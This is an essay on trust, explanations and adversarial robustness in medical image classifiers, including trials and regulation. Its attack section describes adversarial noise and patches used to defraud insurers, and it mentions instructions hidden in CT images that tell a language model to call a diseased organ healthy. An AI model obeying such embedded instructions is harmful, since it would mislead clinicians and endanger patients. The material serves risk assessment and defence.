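An attack benchmark would not reveal the classifier's reliance on the drain either, because a drain, like a hospital's marker, is too conspicuous for small changes to the image to erase or imitate. The classifier's robust accuracy could stay close to 96.2%, and the benchmark would rank it above a classifier that relied on the faint edge of the lung, even though the latter would be more useful in the emergency department.

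## Must a model's features be meaningful for clinicians to trust it?

Nobody can yet list every feature a medical model uses, so hospitals have to decide how much it matters whether those features make sense to a doctor. Some philosophers and clinicians think doctors should not act on a diagnosis if they can't follow the reasons for it. Others think a well-tested model deserves the same confidence as a drug that works for unknown reasons. The two sides disagree partly about what "trust" means.

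### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treat trust as an attitude of the user and trustworthiness as a property of the model. Both depend on a "contract", meaning what the user expects the model to do. A model is trustworthy if it can fulfil the contract, and a user trusts it if they believe it can and accept the risk of being wrong. A classifier that reports a collapsed lung whenever it detects a chest drain, which is a treatment for the condition, may fulfil a contract to be right on 96% of X-rays like these, but it cannot fulfil one to find patients who have not yet been treated.

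Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. In principle, one can test this by making the model worse and seeing whether trust falls. A doctor who trusts a model because of its polished interface would still trust it after it got worse, so that trust is unwarranted even if the model is good. Some of the students' trust in robust classifiers was probably unwarranted too, since they trusted these classifiers more because of their cleaner saliency maps, even though the classifiers were less accurate.

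Jacovi and colleagues describe two routes to warranted trust. Users can learn how the model really reasons and find that it matches their idea of good reasoning, or they can see the model perform well in tests that resemble its future use. Similarly, people trust doctors who cite good studies or have a long record of correct diagnoses.

Reliance is a behaviour, which Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measure by how far a clinician's estimate moves towards the model's. If a clinician estimates that a pregnancy has lasted 200 days, sees the model's estimate of 220, and settles on 210, the score is 0.5 because the estimate has moved halfway. Reliance is appropriate if the clinician follows the model when it is more accurate than they are and ignores it when it is less accurate. Clinicians can rely on a model they don't trust,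 for example because a hospital's rules require it.

Hatherley argues in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* that people can rely on a machine but can't trust it. A burglar relies on a homeowner to leave the house at nine every Monday, but he doesn't trust her to do so. A patient trusts the doctor who has treated him for 15 years. Some philosophers say the difference is goodwill, because the patient expects the doctor to care about his interests. Others say it is obligation, because the patient's trust gives the doctor a duty, and the doctor deserves blame for neglecting it. A model has no motives, and it makes little sense to blame it for a missed diagnosis, so Hatherley would call a good model reliable but not trustworthy.

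Mainz (2023) replies in *Medical AI* that at least one philosophical account of trust does not rule out trusting machines. Another reply is that trust means relying on something with little monitoring, which a doctor could do with a model.

This dispute doesn't settle whether features need to be meaningful. A classifier has no goodwill, whether it detects lung opacity or a hospital's marker. If Hatherley is right, neither classifier can deserve trust in the full sense, but one may still be much more reliable than the other.

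### The case for requiring meaningful features

The argument begins with the fact that no test set covers every situation in which doctors will use a model. If a condition affects one patient in 1,000, a random test set of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of including nobody with it. The hospital may also buy a new scanner after the test.

Drugs have the same problem, since patients in ordinary clinics differ from those in trials in age, sex and other illnesses. Doctors prescribe them anyway. Meaningful features don't remove the problem, because a classifier that correctly detects opacity in adults may misread a child's chest. The limits of testing are therefore a reason for caution with any model, and the argument needs a further premise to favour models with meaningful features.

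According to that premise, reasons that hold in general predict a model's behaviour in new conditions better than its past accuracy does. Fluid in the lung looks white on X-rays in every hospital because it absorbs more radiation than air, but a marker predicts pneumonia only where a hospital with many pneumonia patients happens to use it. Knowing which of the two a classifier uses therefore helps us predict how it will perform in hospitals where nobody has tested it.

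Critics answer that plausible medical reasons have often turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to try to protect them. They stopped the trial early because the people who took the supplements developed lung cancer and died at higher rates than those who didn't.

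These cases are a good argument against accepting reasons in place of tests, but not against using both. Suppose two classifiers are equally accurate on the same patients, but one uses opacity and the other uses the marker. A new hospital should prefer the first. The COVID-19 classifiers that relied partly on markers and positioning did much worse on data from elsewhere.

The last premise is that clinicians can catch a model's error only if they understand why it gave its answer. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes a version of this as the reconciliation problem. If a radiologist sees clear lungs and the model reports pneumonia, the radiologist has no rational way to resolve the disagreement without knowing why the model reported it. If the radiologist learned that the model had reacted to a marker in the image, it would be easy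 to decide to reject the model's answer.

But doctors can also check a diagnosis against blood tests, the course of the illness and their own reading of the image, and they can learn from past disagreements with the model. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports that clinicians' first diagnoses differed from the model's in 499 of 1,300 assessments of ear images. In the 395 cases where clinicians then accepted the model's diagnosis, 95.9% of their final diagnoses were correct, compared with 31.7% in the 104 cases where they rejected it. These figures give clinicians a reason to defer to the model more often, whatever features it uses, but don't help them recognise when it is wrong.

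The premises also require different people to understand the model. Predicting how a model will behave at a new hospital only requires a developer or auditor to know which features it uses. But a clinician needs a faithful explanation of an individual patient's diagnosis to catch an error in it. Meaningful features make such an explanation possible but don't provide it.

In *Trustworthy AI in Medical Image Analysis*, Zuluaga, Išgum and Bach Cuadra include both kinds of evidence in their framework. Good data and a sound model form the base, monitoring and human feedback come next, and explanations come last. Robustness matters at every level, but by robustness they mean consistent performance under unexpected conditions, and resistance to changes of a few grey levels is only a small part of that.

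### The case for relying on tested performance

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. *The Allure of Simplicity* calls the resulting defence of opaque models a consistency argument, because it would hold models to the same standard of evidence as other medical interventions. On this argument, if trials are enough to justify prescribing lithium, they should also be enough to justify using a classifier. If hospitals choose a less accurate model because doctors can understand it, some patients' diseases will go undetected.

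The comparison with drugs is imperfect. A lithium tablet is the same in every hospital and acts on biology that patients largely share. A classifier's input also depends on the scanner, the patient's position and local habits, and many shortcuts come from these. A successful trial of a classifier at one hospital is therefore weaker evidence about the next hospital than a successful drug trial would be. This is a reason to test models at more hospitals and to repeat the tests, but testing may still be enough.

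Both sides of this debate can cite a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. Advocates of understandable models point out that a hospital could have used these ratings to send asthma patients home. Their opponents reply that the predictions were accurate for patients who got the usual care, and that it would have been a mistake to use them to decide who needed intensive care, because nobody had tested the network for that. The opponents are right, but developers have to suspect such a problem before they can test for it, and an understandable model makes the problem easier to notice.

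Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the most detailed account of how a doctor could be justified in believing an opaque model. They call it computational reliabilism. Their central claim is roughly that

$$P(\text{next results are trustworthy}\mid\text{reliable process})\;>\;P(\text{next results are trustworthy}\mid\text{earlier success was luck}).$$

A doctor who has good evidence that a model is a reliable process may therefore believe its next result without following the steps that led to it. The evidence comes from four sources:

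- checks of the model against known solutions and experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which examines whether results reflect something real or an artefact of the model;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't replace such evidence. If a second program explains a classifier's diagnoses, the doctor has to know whether it describes the classifier correctly, and the second program may be just as opaque. They still think some insight into a model's workings can add to the evidence that the model is reliable.

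But a process is reliable only under certain conditions. The pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals was fairly reliable at the two hospital systems that supplied its training data. Checks against their data and a history of success there would have supported the conclusion that it was reliable. To know whether it is reliable elsewhere, someone has to test it there or find out which features it uses. Durán and Jongsma recognise that reliability can differ between institutions, and cite a cancer-treatment system used in New York and Copenhagen.

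They also deny that a justified belief is enough to justify treatment. Suppose a reliable model predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both accept the prediction and want to protect the baby, but they disagree about how to weigh the risk of sepsis against the risk of side effects. Knowing which features the model used would not settle that disagreement.

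In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) add that current explanations can mislead doctors about individual patients. A method might highlight the right region on most X-rays but an irrelevant one on the X-ray a doctor is looking at. Even when the method highlights the right region, the doctor can't tell from it whether the diagnosis is right. A highlighted area over the lower lung could mean that the model detected fluid, or that it mistook the edge of a rib for fluid. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, and oppose requiring explainability for clinical use.

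Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when the input changed.

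The comparison with science only partly works. Engineers know when a simplified model of a bridge is accurate enough because they know what it leaves out, but a doctor usually can't tell which patients' saliency maps are misleading.

### Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice?

Wrong advice can make even experts much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to believe the later ones.

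Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, found that 88% of 33 physicians considered it important that AI explain a diagnosis. Yet half of the participants trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations. That figure includes no comparison with unexplained diagnoses, so it doesn't show whether the explanations made participants more or less likely to trust false ones.

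Experiments that do make this comparison have had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals, 13 of which measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no clear difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, where a mistake would affect a patient.

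A larger experiment tested whether explanations help clinicians recognise a biased model. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure, and their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they got biased advice with explanations. The explanations did not help them recognise the bias. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) concludes from the same experiment only that explanations did not prevent the harm, and the result doesn't mean that they caused it.

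Explanations can improve overall performance without helping people recognise errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If 80% of the advice were correct, participants would have responded correctly 63.9% of the time without explanations and 67.2% with them, and the whole gain would have come from agreeing with the model more often.

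Nicolson and colleagues studied clinicians individually. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the length of pregnancies from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with both the estimate and explanations that compared parts of the image with images from the training data.

| | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 days |
| Clinicians with the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
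| Clinicians with the estimate and an explanation | 14.3 days |
| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The small gain from explanations was not statistically significant, and ten participants are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Some clinicians did worse with explanations than without them. With explanations, one clinician's rate of agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. On average, explanations made the clinicians slightly more confident but did not significantly change their trust or reliance. The clinicians would have done better by copying the model's estimates, so their main problem was relying on it too little. But they are not trained to estimate the length of a pregnancy by eye, and they may rely on models differently in tasks they know well.

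The best evidence for explanations comes from an experiment on chest X-rays by Senoner and colleagues, which Hatherley and colleagues cite. Radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they saw saliency maps as well as the model's predictions. They were also more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a benefit from explanations modelled on a dermatologist's reasoning.

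The type of explanation and the user's experience may account for some of the differences. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites an experiment in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with those based on typical examples. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin diagnosis in which explanations made lay people more likely to defer to AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

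These experiments weaken the claim that current explanations let clinicians catch errors. They provide much less evidence about the value of meaningful features, because they change what the clinician sees without changing which features the model uses. A model could rely entirely on signs of disease and still come with a confusing explanation map. An experiment on the features themselves would compare two equally accurate models, one of which uses a known shortcut, and measure how well clinicians work with each when the shortcut fails.

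### A person's sex in a retinal photograph

Ophthalmologists did not know that a retinal photograph could reveal a person's sex until neural networks learned to predict it. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) write in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that Poplin and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.97 in 2018, and that nobody had replicated the result two years later.

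Other teams have since found the same kind of signal, though with less accurate networks. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a model with a tool that requires no programming. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, the model was trained on 175,825 photographs and was 86.5% accurate on familiar data and 78.6% on outside data. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, studied a mixed group of clinic patients and reached an AUC of 0.80 with photographs and 0.90 with three-dimensional retinal scans.

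If half the people in the outside data were women, so that guessing would have been right 50% of the time, Korot and colleagues' model kept about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. Most of what it had learned therefore carried over to new data, but some did not, perhaps because it came from the camera or the choice of patients.

A rule that models may use only features that experts recognise would have excluded this signal, even though it is real. Heat maps didn't make it recognisable. They showed that the model of Korot and colleagues responded strongly to the fovea, the centre of sharpest vision, but not what the signal was. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* describes an attempt to replace the opaque signal with a "sex index", calculated from quantities that researchers can measure in the photographs, and to compare it with body height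 and the length of the eye. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* takes the same approach to health and smoking. Such work could eventually make the signal meaningful to experts.

The example also illustrates a problem with relying on accuracy alone. Suppose an eye disease affects 20% of men and 5% of women. In a group with equal numbers of each, a model that detects only sex would reach an AUC of 0.67 for the disease, and it would do so at every hospital with similar rates. Doctors already know their patients' sex, so they would learn nothing new from the model. Among only men or only women, its predictions would be no better than guessing.

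Whether experts recognise a feature and whether it is relevant to the disease are therefore separate questions.

| | Relevant to the disease | Not relevant to the disease |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts recognise it** | Lung opacity in pneumonia | A hospital's marker |
| **Experts do not recognise it** | A change in the retina that accompanies a disease but that nobody has described | A trace of one camera's noise |

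Adversarial training doesn't sort features by either question, so it could remove an undescribed sign of disease and keep the marker.

If a model detected a disease from a sign that no ophthalmologist could see, researchers could still gather evidence that the sign was relevant. They could check whether it became stronger as the disease progressed and faded after successful treatment, and whether it predicted the disease within each sex, at each hospital and with each type of camera. That evidence could justify relying on the model. But an ophthalmologist still could not catch a mistake by looking at the photograph, so the clinic would need another way to check the diagnosis, such as a second test.

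## What evidence would justify using a robust model on patients?

The evidence a hospital needs before using a robust model depends on which danger it faces. Someone might tamper with its images, or the images might change without any attacker, for example when the hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients. Adversarial training directly addresses only small, deliberate changes to an image, and a model that withstands attacks may still fail on images from a new scanner.

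### Who would attack a medical classifier?

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) showed that such attacks are technically easy. They trained three ResNet-50s on public medical images and attacked them in two ways. PGD changed the pixels by amounts too small to see. An adversarial patch covered part of the picture with a conspicuous pattern optimised to work on any image. An attacker without access to the model prepares the attack on a separate network of the same design. The table shows each classifier's accuracy.

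| Classifier | Unaltered images | PGD, with access | PGD, without access | Patch, without access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung on chest X-rays | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% | 9.7% |
| Diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% | 3.9% |
| Melanoma in skin photographs | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% | 1.4% |

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) describes who might have a motive for such attacks. American dermatologists usually earn a fee for each procedure, and a court sentenced one in Florida to 22 years in prison after more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. Suppose an insurer pays to remove a mole only if a classifier calls it malignant. A dishonest dermatologist could add adversarial noise to photographs of harmless moles so that the classifier calls them malignant. If he chose borderline moles, on which experts disagree,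 a human reviewer could hardly prove the fraud. Submitting a photograph of another patient's melanoma would be simpler, but an insurer could detect the swap because medical images are often as distinctive as fingerprints.

Others in the health system also have motives to alter images. A company testing a cancer drug could alter patients' post-treatment scans so that a classifier measures their tumours as smaller than they are. An insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier finds diabetic eye disease could add noise to mildly positive photographs so that the classifier misses the disease.

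In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that attacks of this kind had "yet to be found" in health care, and no well-documented case seems to have appeared since. Hospitals do suffer cruder attacks. In *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection*, Behrends reports from a 2026 radiology congress that one phishing email forced a county's health service to work with pen and paper for months. Speakers there also warned about instructions hidden in a CT image that tell a language model to describe a diseased organ as healthy. Adversarial training against changes of a few grey levels would not stop phishing emails, and it was not designed to stop hidden instructions.

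The financial setting that worried Finlayson and colleagues is now partly in place. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes a pilot programme in which AI helps decide what Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, will cover. An 83-year-old man with a painful back condition learned of the AI's role only after Medicare refused him a steroid injection for the third time. Private insurers are also strengthening their defences against fraud committed with AI, according to *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (Recamara, 2026).

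Such cases raise the question of whose interests robustness would serve. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain that a patient needs a strong painkiller and types phrases into the record to get the prescription past an insurer's algorithm. Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects that many "attacks" resemble the workarounds people use to correct a system's mistakes, and that the proposed remedies may do more harm than good. The objection is fair when the system decides on payment, because making the system harder to influence also makes a wrongful refusal harder to correct. It is much weaker for a classifier that only helps a radiologist find disease.

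### Checking images without changing the model

Finlayson and colleagues also suggest a defence that doesn't change the model. When the scanner takes an image, it computes and stores a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. Before the classifier reads the image, the hospital recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. A mismatch shows that the file has changed, but not whether an attacker or routine compression changed it.

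Hashing doesn't reduce diagnostic accuracy, whereas adversarial training usually does. Hashing fails if the attacker changes the picture before the scanner records it, for instance by fixing a patch to the lens or holding the camera at a chosen angle. But adversarial training with a limit of four grey levels doesn't cover patches or rotations either.

Verifying medical images is difficult because hospitals' computer systems can be slow and expensive to change. As late as 2013, most American hospitals used a catalogue of disease codes from 1978, and replacing it cost large centres up to $20 million each. A hospital that can't verify its images has more reason to want a robust model, particularly if it accepts images from outside.

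### How many changed images would make robustness worthwhile?

For most hospitals, unintended changes are a more common danger than deliberate attacks. A manufacturer updates the software that processes the X-rays, a ward starts using a portable machine, or a new infection changes who comes to the emergency department. A model may then do worse without anyone noticing.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what a hospital would have to know. A standard model finds 90% of cases on familiar images and 60% on shifted ones, meaning images that differ from its training data. A robust model finds 85% and 80%. If a share *s* of the cases comes from shifted images, the two models find the same number when

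$$0.90-0.30\,s \;=\; 0.85-0.05\,s ,$$

which gives *s* = 0.2. Both models then find 84% of cases. If fewer than 20% of the cases come from shifted images, the standard model finds more, and above 20% the robust one does.

The result depends heavily on the 20-point gain on shifted images. If the robust model found only 65% of the cases in those images, the break-even share would rise to 50%, and at 60% the robust model would never find more cases than the standard one. Evidence for a large gain comes mostly from artificially blurred and noisy images. Han and colleagues' test on X-rays from another institution, which is closer to what a hospital needs, showed no clear advantage for robust networks.

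False alarms also matter, especially when a disease is rare. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 patients (2%) have the disease. Of the other 9,800, the standard model gives a false alarm for 5% and the robust model for 7%, and these rates are the same for all kinds of image.

| Share of shifted images | Cases found, standard | Cases found, robust | False alarms, standard | False alarms, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
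| 0% | 180 | 170 | 490 | 686 |
| 20% | 168 | 168 | 490 | 686 |
| 50% | 150 | 165 | 490 | 686 |
| 100% | 120 | 160 | 490 | 686 |

At the break-even point, where both models find the same number of cases, the robust model gives 196 more false alarms. About one in four of the standard model's alarms is correct, compared with one in five of the robust model's. When half the images are shifted, the robust model finds 15 more cases but gives 13 more false alarms for each extra case.

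The difference between the models' totals can nearly disappear if the standard model also gives more false alarms on shifted images. If the false-alarm rates on those images are 15% for the standard model and 8% for the robust one, the totals at the 20% point are 686 and 706. A developer can also trade missed cases for false alarms by moving the threshold at which a model reports disease. A fair comparison therefore requires setting both thresholds to give the same number of false alarms, then counting the missed cases.

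The same arithmetic applies to attacks. Suppose the standard model misses every attacked case and the robust model finds 70% of them, with no other shift in the images. Someone would have to attack one case in 15 before the robust model found more cases overall. That rate seems implausible for attacks meant to hide disease, since nobody has documented one.

A yearly average can also mislead, because when a department replaces its only scanner, its share of shifted images can go from zero to 100% in a day. The hospital could respond by using a robust model, but it could also send unfamiliar images straight to a radiologist or retrain the standard model on images from the new scanner. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (AIX-COVNET Collaboration, 2025) describes automatic checks developed and tested with data from 39 centres in seven countries. A robust model should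 have to beat a standard model with such checks, because that is the realistic alternative.

### From stored images to live patients

The evidence for a medical model usually comes in stages, and each stage puts more patients at risk if the model is bad.

External validation comes before any use in care. Researchers fix the model and its threshold, then test it on stored images from patients at hospitals that supplied no training data. For a robust model, they should include images from before and after a real change of scanner, and run a comparable standard model on the same patients. The results can show whether the 60% and 80% in the example are close to the real figures. Researchers also need a shortcut audit, because external validation can't detect a shortcut that works at all the hospitals tested. Nor can it show what doctors will do with the model's answers.

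Small studies are likely to make robust models look better than they are. If a model finds 85% of 200 cases, the margin of error is about five points either way, which is as large as the robust model's loss on familiar images in the example. Testing both models on the same 200 patients doesn't necessarily narrow the margin enough. A study with 200 familiar cases and 200 shifted ones would almost certainly detect a gain of 20 points on the shifted cases but could easily miss a loss of five on the familiar ones. Halving the margin takes about four times as many cases.

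In a reader study, doctors diagnose stored images with and without the model's help. Researchers can see whether the model's advice improves the doctors' decisions, and whether doctors still notice disease when the advice is wrong. But the doctors know that their mistakes won't harm any patients. The image set also contains far more disease than they usually see, because 500 ordinary images at 2% prevalence would include only ten cases. The six radiologists in Han and colleagues' paper only rated saliency maps, so they were not taking part in this kind of study.

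During silent running, the model processes every new image in the hospital, but the staff treating the patients don't see its answers. This exposes problems that a curated dataset leaves out, such as missing files, unusual views and X-rays of patients who can't stand. It also measures the hospital's share of shifted images, which the break-even calculation requires and studies elsewhere can't supply. If the hospital runs both a standard and a robust model, it can compare them on its own patients.

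Silent running still requires someone to establish which patients were ill. If the hospital treats the radiologists' reports as the truth, every case that the model finds and the radiologists miss counts as a false alarm. Later scans, laboratory tests and return visits are more reliable but take longer to collect. Silent running also can't show whether patients benefit, because nobody acts on the model's results. The hospital can next let a few doctors use the model under close supervision, and then a randomised trial can compare care with and without it.

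### What the MASAI trial tested

The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden shows what a randomised trial adds. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal. In the other group, an AI system marked suspicious findings for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them read it, as Lund University explains.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, for 105,915 women. Interval cancers are those that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

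| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got no false alarm) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The top of the interval is an 18% increase, just inside that limit, so the AI group's result was non-inferior. The trial did not show that AI lowers the rate, so ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) overstates the result. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer larger ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present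 these counts as descriptive only.

The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because AI-supported screening found about 76 more cancers but prevented only about 11 interval cancers, if it prevented any. The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers in the AI group, compared with about 262 and 93 in the control group. Some of the additional cancers would probably have caused symptoms or shown up at a later screening, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have harmed the women. Reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to where they began, which are more likely to remain harmless.

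ICT&health reports that an earlier analysis also found a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading work. For a health service short of radiologists, the same rate of interval cancers with much less work may be reason enough to adopt the system.

MASAI tested a way of organising screening, so its results include all the effects of the AI's risk scores and marks, such as how radiologists reacted to them. It did not test which features the AI used. If the AI relied partly on traces that the mammography equipment left in the images, the trial would still be good evidence about care with that equipment, but it would provide little evidence about care after the equipment is replaced. The first woman entered the trial in April 2021 and the main result appeared in January 2026, so hospitals may now be choosing among versions of the AI that the trial never tested.

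Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of a medical model that its makers describe as adversarially trained. Companies rarely disclose how they train their products, so a product already tested in a trial might have been trained this way. But a trial that compared the product with ordinary care couldn't show what adversarial training contributed. That would require a third group of patients, whose doctors used an otherwise identical version trained without it.

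### Monitoring after release

A model that passed every earlier test can still perform worse when something in the hospital changes. Zuluaga and colleagues recommend checking each incoming image for missing data, poor quality and differences from the training images. During training, developers can discard a bad image, but a patient still needs a diagnosis, so the hospital has to correct the image, retake it or pass it to a person.

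Input checks can't show whether the diagnoses are right. The number of patients the model flags is available every day, but it can hide a large drop in the share of cases found. With 2% prevalence and only familiar images, the invented robust model would flag about 214 of every 2,500 patients. If it began finding only 60% of cases instead of 85%, it would flag about 201. The number varies by up to 28 in either direction by chance alone, so nobody would notice from it that the model was missing many more sick patients.

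Starting from confirmed diagnoses is far more informative. About 50 of those 2,500 patients have the disease, and the hospital can look up whether the model flagged each of them. It should find that the model flagged about 42 or 43. If the model now caught only 60% of cases, the expected number would be 30, far outside the usual variation. But if radiologists come to rely on the model and miss the patients it misses, some of those patients may never get a confirmed diagnosis and won't appear in the count.

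### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including diagnostic software, published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. It covers applications to sell a device and the device's management afterwards. The guidance was still a draft on 2 October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it was among the agency's top priorities for the coming year. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA expects developers to describe the model's architecture, test it on representative groups of patients, address bias and monitor performance after release. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance is not legally enforceable, though a company that ignores it would need another way to satisfy the agency.

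The FDA's final guidance on planned changes to a model, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a manufacturer describe future updates, and how it will test them, in its original application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the manufacturer can then make those updates without a new application for each, while other changes still require a new application.

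Retraining a robust model can change its features without changing its accuracy. In Margeloiu and colleagues' study, even shuffling the training images differently changed the saliency maps. A good change plan would therefore repeat both the shortcut tests and the accuracy tests after each update.

In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. They must also address adversarial examples where appropriate, but the article sets no ε and no minimum robust accuracy. The article refers to attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit a system's weaknesses. Many of the attackers Finlayson and colleagues describe are doctors and insurers who are allowed to submit images, so it is unclear how far this requirement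 covers them.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a product already subject to EU safety law (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*). The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that AI-enabled medical devices belong to the second group, so the later date applies to a chest X-ray classifier. These devices must also continue to meet the EU's separate rules on medical devices. Software that decides who qualifies for public health care would generally fall under the earlier date.

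None of these rules specifies a test of whether a model uses signs of disease. The FDA's draft comes closest, because a developer who looks for bias and reports results for separate groups of patients may discover some shortcuts. If those checks miss the shortcut, a company could comply even though its classifier relies on a hospital's marker, as long as the marker worked in all its test hospitals.

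Researchers have also agreed on reporting standards, which are checklists of what a published study should disclose.

| Standard | Kind of study | Example for a chest X-ray classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Development or validation of a model that predicts a probability | Checking whether patients given a 30% risk of pneumonia have it 30% of the time |
| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy compared with a reference diagnosis | Counting missed cases and false alarms at a new hospital |
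| DECIDE-AI | Early, small-scale use in live care | The first weeks in which doctors see the model's answers |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials | Comparing patients' outcomes with and without the classifier |

A study can follow a reporting checklist perfectly and still show that the model is poor. Reporting standards still help, because they make it harder to leave out unfavourable details. CONSORT-AI, for example, requires researchers to analyse the system's errors or explain why they didn't.

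### An evidence file for one chest X-ray classifier

A hospital could bring all this together in a file that states how to test each claim about a model and what result would be unacceptable. The example below is for an imaginary adversarially trained classifier that flags pneumonia on adults' X-rays in an emergency department. Radiologists read every X-ray, starting with the flagged ones. The numbers are invented, and a real hospital would choose its own based on the harm a missed or delayed diagnosis does.

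| Claim | Test | Pass mark | Result that would stop its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| It finds most pneumonias | External validation with 400 confirmed cases | At least 85% found, with false alarms for at most 7% of other patients | Fewer than 80% found |
| It copes with changed equipment | The same count for portable machines and each new scanner, with 100 cases for each | At least 80% found on every machine | Fewer than 70% found on a machine, which ends its use there |
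| It uses signs of pneumonia | Edited X-rays with all four combinations of opacity and hospital marker, plus control edits | Removing the opacity removes the flag in 90% of cases, and swapping the marker changes at most 2% of answers | Swapping the marker changes more than 5% of answers |
| Small-scale tampering doesn't hide pneumonia | AutoAttack and an attack designed for this model, with changes of up to four grey levels | At least 70% of cases still found | A new attack lowers this below 50%, and the hospital has no other way to verify its images |
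| Its robustness is worth the cost | Six months of silent running beside a standard model with image checks, at equal false alarms | It finds more cases than the standard model | The standard model finds as many or more |
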